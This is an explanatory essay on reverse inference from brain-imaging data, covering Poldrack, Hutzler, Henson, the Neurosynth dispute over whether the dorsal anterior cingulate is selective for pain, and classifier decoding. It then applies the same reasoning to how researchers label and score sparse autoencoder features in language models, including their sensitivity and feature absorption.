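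This evidence may favour the emotion theory only slightly, however. Suppose that 80% of the people who decide by rule would also feel distress at the thought of pushing someone. Even if a researcher knew that a person felt distress, the probability of the emotion theory would rise only from 0.5 to 0.56. A scan cannot establish distress with certainty, and if the area is active in 60% of cases with distress and 30% of cases without it, its activity raises the probability only to 0.53. The other half of Greene's result may count for more, because areas linked to reasoning by rules were less active for the personal dilemmas, although the rule theory holds that people reason this way in both kinds.

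Calzavarini and Cevolani list Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson (2016) among those who would infer processes from whole networks of regions, because a network may be more selective than any of its parts. Suppose one region responds to fear and novelty, and another responds to novelty and pain. Neither region's activity is enough to identify novelty, but activity in both suggests it. The inference can still be wrong, because fear and pain together would produce the same pattern, and a network can take part in several processes just as a region can.

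### Staying within one task

Florian Hutzler (2014) kept Poldrack's theorem but made every probability in it depend on the task. With T for the task, the formula becomes:

P(X | Z, T) = P(Z | X, T) × P(X | T) / [P(Z | X, T) × P(X | T) + P(Z | not X, T) × P(not X | T)]

Poldrack had already said that the prior depends on the task. Hutzler conditioned the two activation rates on the task as well, arguing that a region's other functions matter only if they could occur in that task.

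His example, as Del Pinal and Nathan retell it, concerns the left fusiform gyrus, an area on the underside of the brain. Suppose it responds both when people look up a word in their mental vocabulary and when they see faces. A researcher shows people written words and finds the area active. Its response to faces should not weaken the conclusion that people looked up the words, because the task has no faces in it. Suppose the area is active in 60% of cases of looking up words and, mostly because of face experiments, in 30% of all other cases. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.67. If the second rate falls to 5% among people reading words, the ratio is 12 and the same prior rises to 0.92.

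Del Pinal and Nathan use this reasoning to defend inferences from amygdala activity. Critics had pointed out that the amygdala also responds to strong smells, sexual images, trustworthy faces, moving bodies and sharp contours. The footbridge and switch dilemmas do not differ in any of these, so none of them can explain why activity differs between the dilemmas. Novelty is harder to rule out. The philosopher John Bickle suggested to them that people are less used to being asked to use someone as a tool than to weighing numbers of lives. They doubt that this makes the footbridge dilemma more novel in the relevant sense, but say experimenters could test this by varying how novel each kind of dilemma is.

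The rates that Hutzler's proposal requires are hard to find. To count how often the area is active when people do a word task without looking up the words, a researcher needs another way to tell that they are not looking them up. Databases are not much help either. Del Pinal and Nathan complain that BrainMap does not let researchers separate out experiments that repeat the same or a similar task, so one popular task can distort the rates. They concede that nobody can calculate a meaningful probability of fear from amygdala activity in Greene's study.

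Some critics also call reverse inference circular, because researchers first assume that a task engages a process, note which area is active, and then use that area to detect the process in similar tasks. Del Pinal and Nathan reply that researchers can link areas to emotions through simple tasks that have nothing to do with morality, such as showing people frightening things. This avoids the circularity, but the rates then come from a different task, and Hutzler's formula requires rates from the same one.

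Poldrack (2013) replied in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* when Hutzler's paper first appeared online. He agreed with the analysis, and noted that he and Wagner had made the same point about the left prefrontal cortex in 2004, but objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. He argued that they almost always use it where they do not know what to expect, and seldom have earlier data from very similar tasks. Greene's study fits this description, since the team had few earlier scans of people making moral judgments.

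Hutzler's formula also needs to be changed to handle a contrast, because it has room for only one task and one result. Greene's evidence is that there was more activity in one task than in another. Del Pinal and Nathan therefore pair each result with its task and calculate the probability of emotion given activity in the footbridge dilemma and no activity in the switch dilemma. This rules out any process that the two dilemmas engage equally, but not one that the researchers failed to match between them.

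### Suggesting a process and accepting one

Calzavarini and Cevolani think the debate has confused two uses of reverse inference, both of which are forms of abduction. A researcher observes brain activity that would be unsurprising if a certain process were engaged, and so suspects that it was. In weak reverse inference, this suspicion is a reason to test the hypothesis. In strong reverse inference, the researcher accepts the hypothesis because it explains the activity better than the available alternatives.

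Their example of the strong kind is a 2015 paper by Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the brain's inner surface that researchers have linked to several functions. Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth, which collects activation coordinates and frequent terms from thousands of papers. At eight points in the area, they compared how strongly activity was associated with terms for pain, executive processes, conflict and salience. Pain had the strongest association at all eight, and they concluded that the area is selective for pain.

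Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected this on several grounds. He argued that beating three other groups of terms does not make pain the right explanation, since the best of several bad hypotheses can still be false. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also compared pain with the other terms in the database, more than 3,000 of them, but those would not include a process that researchers have not named. Yarkoni also objected to their use of Z-scores, which measure how certain it is that an association exists, not how strong it is. A weak association can have a high Z-score if enough papers report it. In his view, activity in this area in a particular study shows "almost nothing" about whether anyone is in pain.

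Calzavarini and Cevolani find this verdict too pessimistic, because neuroscientists have not yet settled how to compare such hypotheses. Yarkoni prefers the posterior probability, while Poldrack used the Bayes factor, and the two measures can rank hypotheses differently. Pain appears in 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth and memory in 16%. With these shares as priors, activity with a Bayes factor of 5 for pain and 1.2 for memory would give posteriors of 0.15 for pain and 0.19 for memory. The activity would be stronger evidence for pain, even though memory would be more probable. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a person is in pain needs the posterior, and Yarkoni's caution is justified on that question.

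The weak kind of reverse inference has had some success. In 2016, Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues used Neurosynth to divide the striatum into five zones and calculated, for each psychological term, how much more often a zone was active in papers that used the term. They found the expected link between the ventral striatum and reward, but also a link between the posterior caudate and both working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had often attributed to the cortex. Pauli's team thought earlier studies had missed this link because most papers on these functions concentrate on the cortex. Researchers who take activity in the posterior caudate as a sign of reward can now test whether it reflects working memory or arithmetic instead.

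A critic could object that weak reverse inference is too easy to make. If a region responds to 20 processes, its activity would be unsurprising under any of them, so this reasoning would justify testing all 20. Likelihood ratios like Pauli's help by ranking the candidates. Another problem is that readers may not be able to tell which kind of inference a paper contains. Calzavarini and Cevolani concede that there is probably no sharp boundary between the kinds.

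Greene's study is easier to defend as weak reverse inference. The scans gave researchers a reason to test whether emotion stops people from pushing, and later experiments tested this without assuming what activity in a brain area means. Del Pinal and Nathan cite work by Valdesolo and DeSteno, who found people more willing to push after being put in a good mood. They also cite studies in which patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or with a form of dementia that dulls emotion, approved of pushing more often than other people. These findings support the emotion theory better than the 2001 scans do.

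### Henson's forward inference

Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, a companion to Poldrack's 2006 paper, proposed an argument that does not require knowing what a brain region does. He called it forward inference, although the term usually means reasoning from a process to the activity it produces. Here, a researcher compares two theories, only one of which holds that two conditions differ in some process. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, the evidence favours the theory that predicts a difference.

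Henson's example is a dispute about how people recognise things they have seen before. According to single-process theories, people rely only on how strong a memory is, while dual-process theories add a separate ability to recall details of the original occasion. Henson's team scanned 11 people as they looked at words and said whether they remembered seeing each one or just knew that they had. A region in the posterior cingulate was more active for "remember" answers, and one in the right frontal cortex for "know" answers. A difference in memory strength alone would not obviously produce opposite effects, so the result seemed to favour dual-process theories.

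He set strict conditions for calling such a difference qualitative. The effect of the condition must differ significantly between the regions. Different patches on two brain maps do not show this, since a region may be active and just miss the statistical threshold. Both regions must also change in the same direction from baseline in at least one condition, because a single process that raises activity in one region and lowers it in the other could produce opposite effects. Few studies at the time reported enough tests to meet these conditions.

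Henson's argument assumes that, within one experiment, the same process does not use different regions in different conditions. Otherwise, a single process could produce both patterns. Because this assumption only has to hold within the experiment, it is much weaker than assuming that a region has a single function. But Henson listed it among his open questions, and scanning the two conditions cannot test it.

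Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, points out that many different findings could support the theory with the extra process, but only a finding of no difference could support the theory without it. Since fMRI often misses real differences, a null result is weak evidence, so Henson's method is better at supporting an extra process than at ruling one out.

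Both theories may also be wrong. Henson's team suspected that the right frontal region was active because people check a vague memory more carefully, so they ran another experiment that asked people how confident they were. The region was most active when confidence was low, whether the person judged the word old or new. This suggested a third theory, in which memory strength varies along a single scale and people check more when a memory falls near the borderline between old and new. Heit proposes applying Bayes' theorem to as many theories as researchers can list, but this again requires prior probabilities and still leaves out any theory nobody has thought of.

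Henson's method could at most show that the personal and impersonal dilemmas in Greene's study engage different processes. Calling one of those processes emotion would still be a reverse inference. The opposite differences that Greene's team found meet part of what the method requires, but they would also have to meet Henson's conditions about the baseline and the regions. Henson gives little weight to the common objection that one condition was simply harder, unless someone can say what makes it harder and vary that while keeping the process of interest constant.

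### Scenarios and answers

Heit considers the comparison between deduction and induction a good example of Henson's method. In deduction a conclusion must follow from the premises, while in induction it is only probable. Four studies made this comparison, and three of them showed people exactly the same arguments in both conditions and changed only the question. All four found somewhat different patterns of brain activity for deduction and induction. Greene's team could not use the same materials in both conditions, because personal and impersonal dilemmas are different stories.

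Quinlan and Cohen's criticism is that Greene's team found differences in brain activity between kinds of scenario, but did not show that people who approved of acting used different areas from people who refused. The emotion theory is meant to explain why people refuse. The scans would look the same if pushing someone were more upsetting to think about regardless of what a person decides, and the rule theory allows for that. This weakens the case for the emotion theory under each of the first two defences. Comparing the theory with a named rival does not help when both allow the same activity, and within a fixed task the researcher still has to connect the activity to the answer.

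They also question inferring how people reasoned from their answers. Researchers have often counted a decision to act as reasoning about consequences and a refusal as following a moral duty or an emotion. This works only if people decide in no other way, each way always leads to the answer assigned to it, and nobody makes mistakes. If half the people in a study choose to act, they may be reasoning differently from the rest, or everyone may be answering at random. Behaviour can strengthen a reverse inference, as Poldrack said, but only if researchers know which process produced it.

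### Applying the defences to a network feature

Suppose that a feature, like the neuron in the earlier example, is labelled "military" but also responds to chess commentary. Researchers who had measured how often it is active on passages about war and on passages about cookery could say that its activity favours war over cookery as the subject of a passage. They could not say that it favours war over chess until they had named chess as a rival and measured that too. Adding a rival takes far less work than in brain imaging, because researchers only have to run more text through the model.

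If the researchers fixed the type of prompt, they could rely on the label for, say, foreign news reports, where chess rarely comes up. They could find the rates that Hutzler needs by reading a sample of reports and counting, because anyone can see whether a report is about war. If the label were "deception", reading the prompt would not show whether the model was deceiving anyone, so the researchers would again need to identify the process independently. Reliable rates for news reports would also not justify using the label on novels.

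The least demanding defence treats the feature's label as a hypothesis. The researchers would predict which new passages should activate the feature and which should not, then check. They can't test the label on the passages that suggested it.

Henson's method would not need the label. If two kinds of prompt activated different features in the right pattern, that would be evidence that the model processes them differently. But his assumption would require a single process to use the same features on both kinds of prompt. This is harder to defend here, because training does not prevent a sparse autoencoder from dividing one process among several features.

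## Measuring how selective brain regions are

Poldrack's estimate for Broca's area depended on staff who had coded each experiment in BrainMap by hand. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) presented a method that covers the whole brain and needs no human coders. It also described Neurosynth, the database that Lieberman and Eisenberger later used to argue that one brain area is selective for pain.

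### How Neurosynth works

Neurosynth builds its maps in four steps:

1. A program extracts the activation coordinates that each published paper reports.
2. It picks out the terms that occur often in the paper's abstract, such as "pain" or "working memory".
3. It links each of these terms to every coordinate in the paper.
4. For each term, it separates the papers that use the term from those that do not, and compares how often the two groups report activity at each point in the brain.

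In December 2022 the database held 507,891 coordinates from 14,371 studies and had 1,334 terms, according to *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition*, a study that used it.

Each term has two maps. For each point in the brain, the forward map gives the probability that a paper reports activity there if it uses the term, and the reverse map gives the probability that a paper uses the term if it reports activity there. Computing the reverse map from the forward map requires a prior for each term, which Neurosynth sets to 0.5 for all of them. As in Costa and colleagues' tool, each value on the reverse map is therefore the likelihood ratio divided by one plus the likelihood ratio. Suppose 15% of the papers that use "pain" report activity at some point, and 5% of the other papers do. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the value on the reverse map is 3/(1 + 3), or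 0.75.

The comparison with other papers matters most for regions that are active in many studies. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, Yarkoni (2015) describes the 2011 analysis's results for pain in two such regions, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The strongest activity was towards the front of both regions on the forward map and further back on the reverse map. The front parts are active in many kinds of studies, so activity there is a poor sign of pain even though painful stimuli reliably produce it.

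### The claim about pain

In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) argued that researchers disagreed about what the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) does because they relied on forward inference. Many tasks activate the area, so supporters of each theory could cite studies in their favour. Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth's reverse inference maps to choose between the theories.

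They began with 21 terms covering pain, executive control, conflict and salience (how much something stands out). On the forward maps, every term showed some reliable activity in the dACC. On the reverse maps, almost all of it disappeared except for "pain", "painful" and "noxious". They then compared one term from each group at eight evenly spaced points along the dACC, counting only z-scores above 3.1.

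| Term | Studies | Points above the threshold | Highest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 410 | 7 of 8 | 11.98 (in the dACC) |
| Executive | 531 | 0 of 8 | 6.67 (anywhere in the brain) |
| Conflict | 246 | 1 of 8 | 5.46 (anywhere in the brain) |
| Salience | 222 | 0 of 8 | 6.09 (anywhere in the brain) |

They also searched all the psychological terms in the database, and "pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight points. They concluded that pain was the only one of these processes that a researcher could reliably infer from activity in the dACC.

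Yarkoni replied on his blog within days. Ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Yarkoni and Poldrack, also sent the journal a letter titled *Pain in the ACC?*. Nobody disputed that pain studies activate part of the dACC more often than most other studies do, and Yarkoni used this as a standard example in his talks. The dispute was about whether that makes the area selective for pain, and whether activity there is a good sign that someone is in pain.

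The two sides also argued about where the dACC is. Lieberman and Eisenberger pointed out that the 2011 paper had plotted it too high, in a neighbouring area involved in movement. Yarkoni admitted the mistake, but replied that their own influential 2003 study had made it too. In that study, they reported dACC activity in people who felt excluded from a game, and inferred that social pain shares mechanisms with physical pain. At the coordinates they reported, the top Neurosynth terms are "SMA" (the supplementary motor area) and "motor", and "pain" has no significant association. The inference therefore fails by the standard they adopted in 2015. They did have newer evidence from a meta-analysis of 33 studies of social rejection, in which the strongest response lay at a point where "pain" is the top term.

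### Equal priors and real frequencies

Lieberman and Eisenberger warned that a value of 0.82 on a reverse map does not mean an 82% chance that the study was about pain. But their claim that researchers can reliably infer pain from activity depends on the real chance. Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, recalculated the map using the actual frequency of "pain", about 3.5%, as the prior. The values had ranged from about 70% to 90% with the equal prior, but now reached at most 15–20%, in the back of the insula. Most points in the dACC were at 10% or less.

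The word "motor" occurs in about 18% of studies. By the same calculation, it was more probable than "pain" throughout the dACC, even though it had lower z-scores in most of that region. Yarkoni concluded that anyone who sees activity in the dACC and has to pick one of the terms he compared should pick "motor".

This is good advice for guessing the topic of an unknown study, but it is weak evidence about what the dACC is selective for. A term unrelated to the area would keep its prior, so "motor" would start at 18%, ahead of "pain", before anyone looked at the brain. Yarkoni conceded that these frequencies reflect what researchers choose to study and may differ greatly from how often people are in pain. He and his colleagues had chosen the equal prior so that common terms would not always rank highest. He argued that a reverse inference needs some prior, and that the choice of prior usually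 affects the answer more than the brain activity does.

Wager's team found 647 studies in Neurosynth with activity within 8 mm of one of the seven points that had counted as selective for pain. They sorted the first 240 by topic from their titles and abstracts instead of using the word counts. Only 12% were about pain, while half were about cognition and 20% about social or emotional processes. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a later review, gives the shares for narrower topics: 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language.

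Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Wager et al*, answered that a flaw in this analysis underestimated the area's contribution to pain, and called for "fair priors". The objection has some merit. "Memory" is a far more common term in the database than "pain", so the 12% for pain and the 12% for memory do not mean the same thing. If the hand-sorted topics were about as common as the words, activity at this point would raise the probability of pain from 3.5% to 12%, a likelihood ratio of 3.8, and lower the probability of memory from 16% to 12%, a ratio of 0.7. This comparison is rough, because sorting papers by topic is different from counting words. Still, it suggests that activity at this point is moderate evidence for pain by Jeffreys's convention, but that 88 of every 100 studies reporting activity there are about something else.

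### Large z-scores for small effects

Lieberman and Eisenberger ran their statistical tests on z-scores because the probabilities for rare terms are unreliable. Yarkoni objected that z-scores measure how certain an association is, not how strong it is. This matters most when some terms are much more common than others. Suppose a point is active in 5% of studies in general. One term appears in 1,600 of 11,000 studies, and the point is active in 8% of them. Another term appears in only 100 studies, and the point is active in 12% of those. The common term has a z-score of about 4.9 and a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The rare term has a lower z-score, about 3.2, but a higher likelihood ratio, 2.4. Ranking the terms by z-score would put the common term first, even though activity at the point is weaker evidence for it.

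When Yarkoni ranked terms by probability, with equal priors, "pain" was no longer the top term at most points in the dACC. At one point, "experiencing" had a probability of 86% and "pain" had 82%. At another, the top terms were "aversive" and "anxiety disorders", both at 79%. At a third, they were "abuse", "incentive delay" and "nociceptive", which refers to detecting harmful stimuli.

These lists are less damaging than they look. Several of the words come from pain research, and rare terms can rank highest by chance, as Yarkoni acknowledged. He thought it best to wait for more data on them. "Pain" also had higher z-scores than "executive", even though "executive" occurred in 121 more studies, so the amount of data can't explain the difference, and pain really does have the stronger association of the two. The z-scores are misleading when "pain" is compared with rarer terms such as "aversive",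 because the database may be too small to show which association is stronger.

Yarkoni also ran a fairer test, comparing "pain" with one other term at a time and using only the studies that mentioned one of the two. Pain studies reported dACC activation significantly more often than studies of emotion or touch did, but not significantly more often than studies of salience, fear or autonomic control (the regulation of functions like heart rate). Each comparison used only a few hundred studies, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

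### Words in place of processes

A reverse map shows how brain activity is associated with the use of a word. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories to transitions*, which uses these maps, notes that Neurosynth does not distinguish increases in a region's activity from decreases. Neurosynth also attaches each term to all of a paper's coordinates, so a study of how pain disturbs memory would link "pain" to the areas that its memory task activated. Wager's team added that "salience" has several meanings, which would make the word's map less precise, and that many papers call the dACC the anterior midcingulate cortex.

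The words in a paper also don't show how strongly the experiment affected people. Pain researchers can heat a probe on someone's arm until it hurts, while emotion researchers usually show pictures, which few people find very upsetting. If the dACC responded equally to pain and to equally strong emotion, the database would still link it more closely to pain. Yarkoni saw a sign of this in his direct comparisons, where pain studies produced more activity than almost any other kind across much of the brain, far beyond the areas that anyone connects with pain. This bias would remain even if experts coded every study perfectly, and he knew of no good way to correct for it.

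### What counts as selective

In their reply to Yarkoni, Lieberman and Eisenberger explained that by "selective" they meant that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other terms of interest do. Yarkoni objected that this definition lets a researcher call a region selective for almost anything by leaving out the right competing terms. He wrote that one could use the same method to publish papers claiming that the dACC is selective for fear, for reward and for autonomic control, all of which had significant associations with parts of the area in Neurosynth.

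Lieberman and Eisenberger left out fear and autonomic control because they believed that the dACC acts as an alarm for many kinds of distress, including both fear and pain. They had also mapped some of these terms in a supplement, where fear and distress had much smaller clusters in the dACC than pain did, and reward appeared mostly at its front end. The alarm theory may be right, but it would make the dACC selective for distress in general, so activity there could not distinguish pain from fear.

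Yarkoni proposed a stricter definition. A region is selective for a function if it is robustly associated with that function and only negligibly with every other readily available alternative, and if the researchers have included the main candidates from the literature. Few regions outside the sensory and motor areas are likely to meet this definition. Wager's team thought it was a mistake to look for a single label, because the dACC has about 550 million neurons and single-cell recordings show that only a small minority respond to pain.

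### Classifying whole patterns

Researchers can work around the low selectivity of single regions by using activity across the whole brain. They train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify which task a person was doing from the pattern of activity over thousands of voxels. Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009), in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States Across Individuals*, did this with 130 people, each of whom had performed one of eight tasks. When tested on people it had not been trained on, the classifier identified the right task 80% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

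If the classifier was equally accurate on all eight tasks and its errors were evenly spread, its classifications had a likelihood ratio of about 28, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area. But this ratio holds only among those eight tasks, because the classifier would have assigned a ninth task to one of them. The tasks also differed in what people saw, how they responded and which mental processes they required, so a correct classification does not show which process produced the pattern.

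Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, tried to decode the components of a task instead. They combined the original scans of 837 people from 30 studies, covering 196 experimental conditions, and labelled each condition with several terms, such as "visual", "faces" and "right hand". Their program first learns to separate related terms, for instance faces from places, and then combines the results to predict which terms apply to a scan. They trained it on all but three of the studies and tested it on scans from those three, repeating this 100 times with different sets of three.

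The measure of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random scan with the term than to a random scan without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program almost always assigned the right terms, and it did better than Neurosynth and two standard classifiers. It did poorly on digits, and the regions it picked out for them made no sense. It was also better at describing scans of new people from a study it had trained on than scans of people from a new study, so some of what it learned was specific to particular experiments.

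A term may be improbable even when a program with a high score on this measure detects it, because the measure ignores how common the term is. Suppose a program detects a term in 80% of the scans that have it and 10% of the scans that don't. If 2% of scans have the term, only about 14% of the program's detections will be right. A classifier can greatly raise the likelihood ratio, but calculating the term's probability still requires a prior, as it does in Poldrack's formula.

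Most of the terms described things an experimenter already knows, such as whether people saw a face or moved their left foot. Calculation and language were the main exceptions. Varoquaux and colleagues acknowledged that higher-level processes were too rare in their studies to decode, and that researchers often disagree about whether a given task involves them. Yet these are the processes that people usually want to infer from a scan.

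Neurosynth probably remains in use partly because it covers more than a thousand terms, while the atlas covers about 20. *Neurofunctional Correlates of Emotional Dysregulation*, a recent meta-analysis, used the Neurosynth terms whose maps correlate most strongly with its own to help interpret its results. This method ranks the terms, but it doesn't give the probability that any of them applies or show how often such rankings are right. More careful coding is slow. *Neurosynth Compose*, which describes a newer web platform for meta-analysis, counts more than 60,000 published studies that link brain anatomy to mental states and notes that a single manual review can take hundreds of hours.

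### Does the brain use what a decoder finds?

The philosophers Nathan and Del Pinal argued in *The Future of Cognitive Neuroscience?* (2017) that inference from patterns of brain activity avoids Poldrack's criticism. A pattern can be distinctive even if every region in it does many other things, as with the networks that Glymour and Hanson had in mind. Researchers can also test a classifier on new scans and count its mistakes, which they can't do with an informal reverse inference in a discussion section.

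Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* (2021), replied that classifiers do not by themselves solve the old problem. Their accuracy shows that a pattern is distinctive among the processes in the training data, but processes outside that data might produce the same pattern. Lieberman and Eisenberger had raised much the same objection in 2015, arguing that a classifier that can tell painful trials from painless ones doesn't show whether working memory would produce the same pattern. Training on more tasks helps, as the 2018 atlas shows, but it still leaves out processes that nobody has scanned.

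Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, argued against the assumption that if a classifier can read some information from a region's activity, the region represents that information. A classifier may use information that the rest of the brain does not. For example, the activity of the retina contains everything a person needs to tell faces from houses, and a good enough program could distinguish them using only that activity, but this would not show that the retina recognises faces.

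Varoquaux and colleagues ran into a related problem because people pressed a button in some of their visual tasks, which added movement signals unrelated to vision. A classifier can detect vision better by using motor areas to subtract these signals, so a researcher who looked at which voxels it relied on would find motor areas among the "visual" ones. To prevent this, the team kept only the voxels that helped predict a term and were also more active when the term applied. This removes areas that only help cancel noise, but not areas like the retina, which respond to the stimulus and carry information about it without using that information to recognise it.

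These objections count most against role assignment. Someone who only wants to know whether a person is in pain can use any pattern that reliably accompanies pain, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without thinking the rash causes the fever. But the pattern may not be reliable in new circumstances. A classifier trained on responses to heated probes might rely on activity that comes from feeling warmth on the arm, and it would then miss a headache. Researchers would have to test it on people with headaches to find out.

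## Measuring how selective network components are

A sparse autoencoder can have a million features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels and to check them, giving each label a score between 0 and 1. Researchers often cite a high average score as evidence that the features are meaningful, but a label's score barely changes if the feature is inactive in most cases of the concept the label names.

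### How a label gets its score

As with the GPT-2 neurons, a language model writes each feature's label after reading passages that activate the feature. Researchers then test the label by having a language model predict, from the label alone, whether the feature is active on other passages (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*).

Bills and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In their version, the language model predicted the neuron's activation on every token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This takes a lot of computation, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that need less computation in 2024. In "detection", the language model identifies which passages contain a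 token that activates the feature. In "fuzzing", researchers highlight some tokens in each passage, and the language model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, describes a fuzzing score on its page *eleuther_fuzz*. The test uses 100 passages on which the feature is active and 100 on which it is not:

score = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

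The true positive rate is the share of active passages that the language model identifies correctly, and the true negative rate is the share of inactive passages it identifies correctly. The score is the average of the two. If the model is right about 90% of the active passages and 80% of the inactive ones, the score is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Neuronpedia takes ten active passages from each of ten bands of activation strength. This guards against the mistake in the army and chess example, because the weaker bands would include chess passages and the label "military" would lose points for them. Other versions of the test cover weak activations less well. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, uses ten active and ten inactive passages per neuron, and chooses the active ones in proportion to their activation strength. It reports an average score of 0.866 for a language model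 designed to have few neurons active at a time, against 0.565 for a small ordinary model and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width.

### Precise features that miss most cases

The true positive rate in this formula is the share of a feature's activations that fit the label, so it estimates the feature's precision. The formula does not include sensitivity, which is the share of passages fitting the label on which the feature is active. Sensitivity also depends on how often the feature is active, which the test fixes at half.

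Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million passages, and its label fits all of them plus one in every thousand of the others, which adds 999. The feature's sensitivity, the share of passages fitting the label on which it is active, is then only about 50%. But its score is 0.9995, and a test with 100 inactive passages would give a perfect score of 1 about nine times out of ten. If the label instead fits one in every hundred of the other passages, the feature's sensitivity is 9%, and its score is still 0.995.

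As with Broca's area, activity is then stronger evidence than inactivity, but the difference is much larger. If a feature has a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 50%, and is again active on one passage in a thousand, its activity has a likelihood ratio of about 5,000 for the concept. Its inactivity has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which only halves the odds. If such a feature were used to detect harmful requests, most of the requests it flagged would be harmful, but it would miss half of all harmful requests.

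High precision can also come from a label that is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe a neuron that is active for pets and is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

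Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Precision alone cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and sensitivity alone cannot separate "pet" from "dog". (Their paper uses the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring rules penalize labels that are too broad. They doubled the number of inputs that a neuron's correct label applied to by adding random ones, then checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001. Balanced accuracy, the rule Neuronpedia uses, fell by that much for only 54% of neurons, because most concepts are rare. If a label fits one input in a thousand, doubling it adds errors on only about a thousandth of the inactive inputs, so the score falls from 1 to 0.9995, even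 though the overlap between the labeled and active inputs falls from 1 to 0.5.

Correlation, the measure that Bills and colleagues used, passed when the inputs were a random sample. It failed with the sampling that Bills's team had used, which took half of the passages from those with the highest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already found that scores were significantly lower on random passages alone, although its features still did better than the alternatives.

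Some rules have the opposite bias and favor narrow labels. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues label a neuron in an image network with the concept that its activation detects best. They score each concept by the area under the ROC curve, which Varoquaux and colleagues used for brain scans. They also test whether the score differs significantly from 0.5, which guards against labels that fit by chance. The best-scoring labels tended to be single narrow classes, and requiring broader labels lowered the scores.

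Oikarinen's team recommends rules that passed its tests, such as correlation on random inputs and overlap, but these need far more text. If a feature is active on one passage in a thousand, a random sample needs about 100,000 passages to include 100 activations, and a person or a language model has to compare each passage with the label.

### New text from a feature's own examples

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity more cheaply. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature, mostly those that activated it most strongly, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. Sensitivity was the share of the new passages that activated the feature. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini the feature's description, because a wrong description could make a sensitive feature appear insensitive.

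They sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million, trained on the middle layer of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, and kept 2,061 for analysis. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored 0.9 or higher. Most of the 1,347 were sensitive, but 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Label scores and sensitivity were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Because each feature was tested on only ten passages, some of the 82 may have seemed less sensitive than they are. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would be active on five or fewer of ten passages about 15% of the time. Chance could hardly explain the results for the 23.

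To test whether the new passages resembled the originals, the team had annotators, at least one of them an author, compare passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They rated all 16 passages written for some other feature as weakly related or unrelated.

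Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders became larger, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in seven autoencoder designs and remained after the team adjusted for how often features were active. Researchers build larger autoencoders to get more specific features, but lower sensitivity is a drawback of doing so.

These averages are probably too high because of how the team chose the features. They excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that were inactive on more than 10% of their own example passages after the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. The second rule was meant to keep missing context from counting as poor sensitivity, but a feature that fails on shortened versions of its own examples may be unreliable. In a separate set of 112 smaller autoencoders,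 this rule removed 36% of features and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. It removed 51% of features from the Gemma autoencoders with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million, so the true decline in sensitivity with size may be steeper. The 82 poor features had already passed this easier version of the sensitivity test.

### Feature absorption

One cause of poor sensitivity is the training rule that makes autoencoders sparse. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that indicate the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder they found a feature that was active on most tokens beginning with S, but inactive on "short". A different feature was active on "short", and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. They call this pattern "feature absorption".

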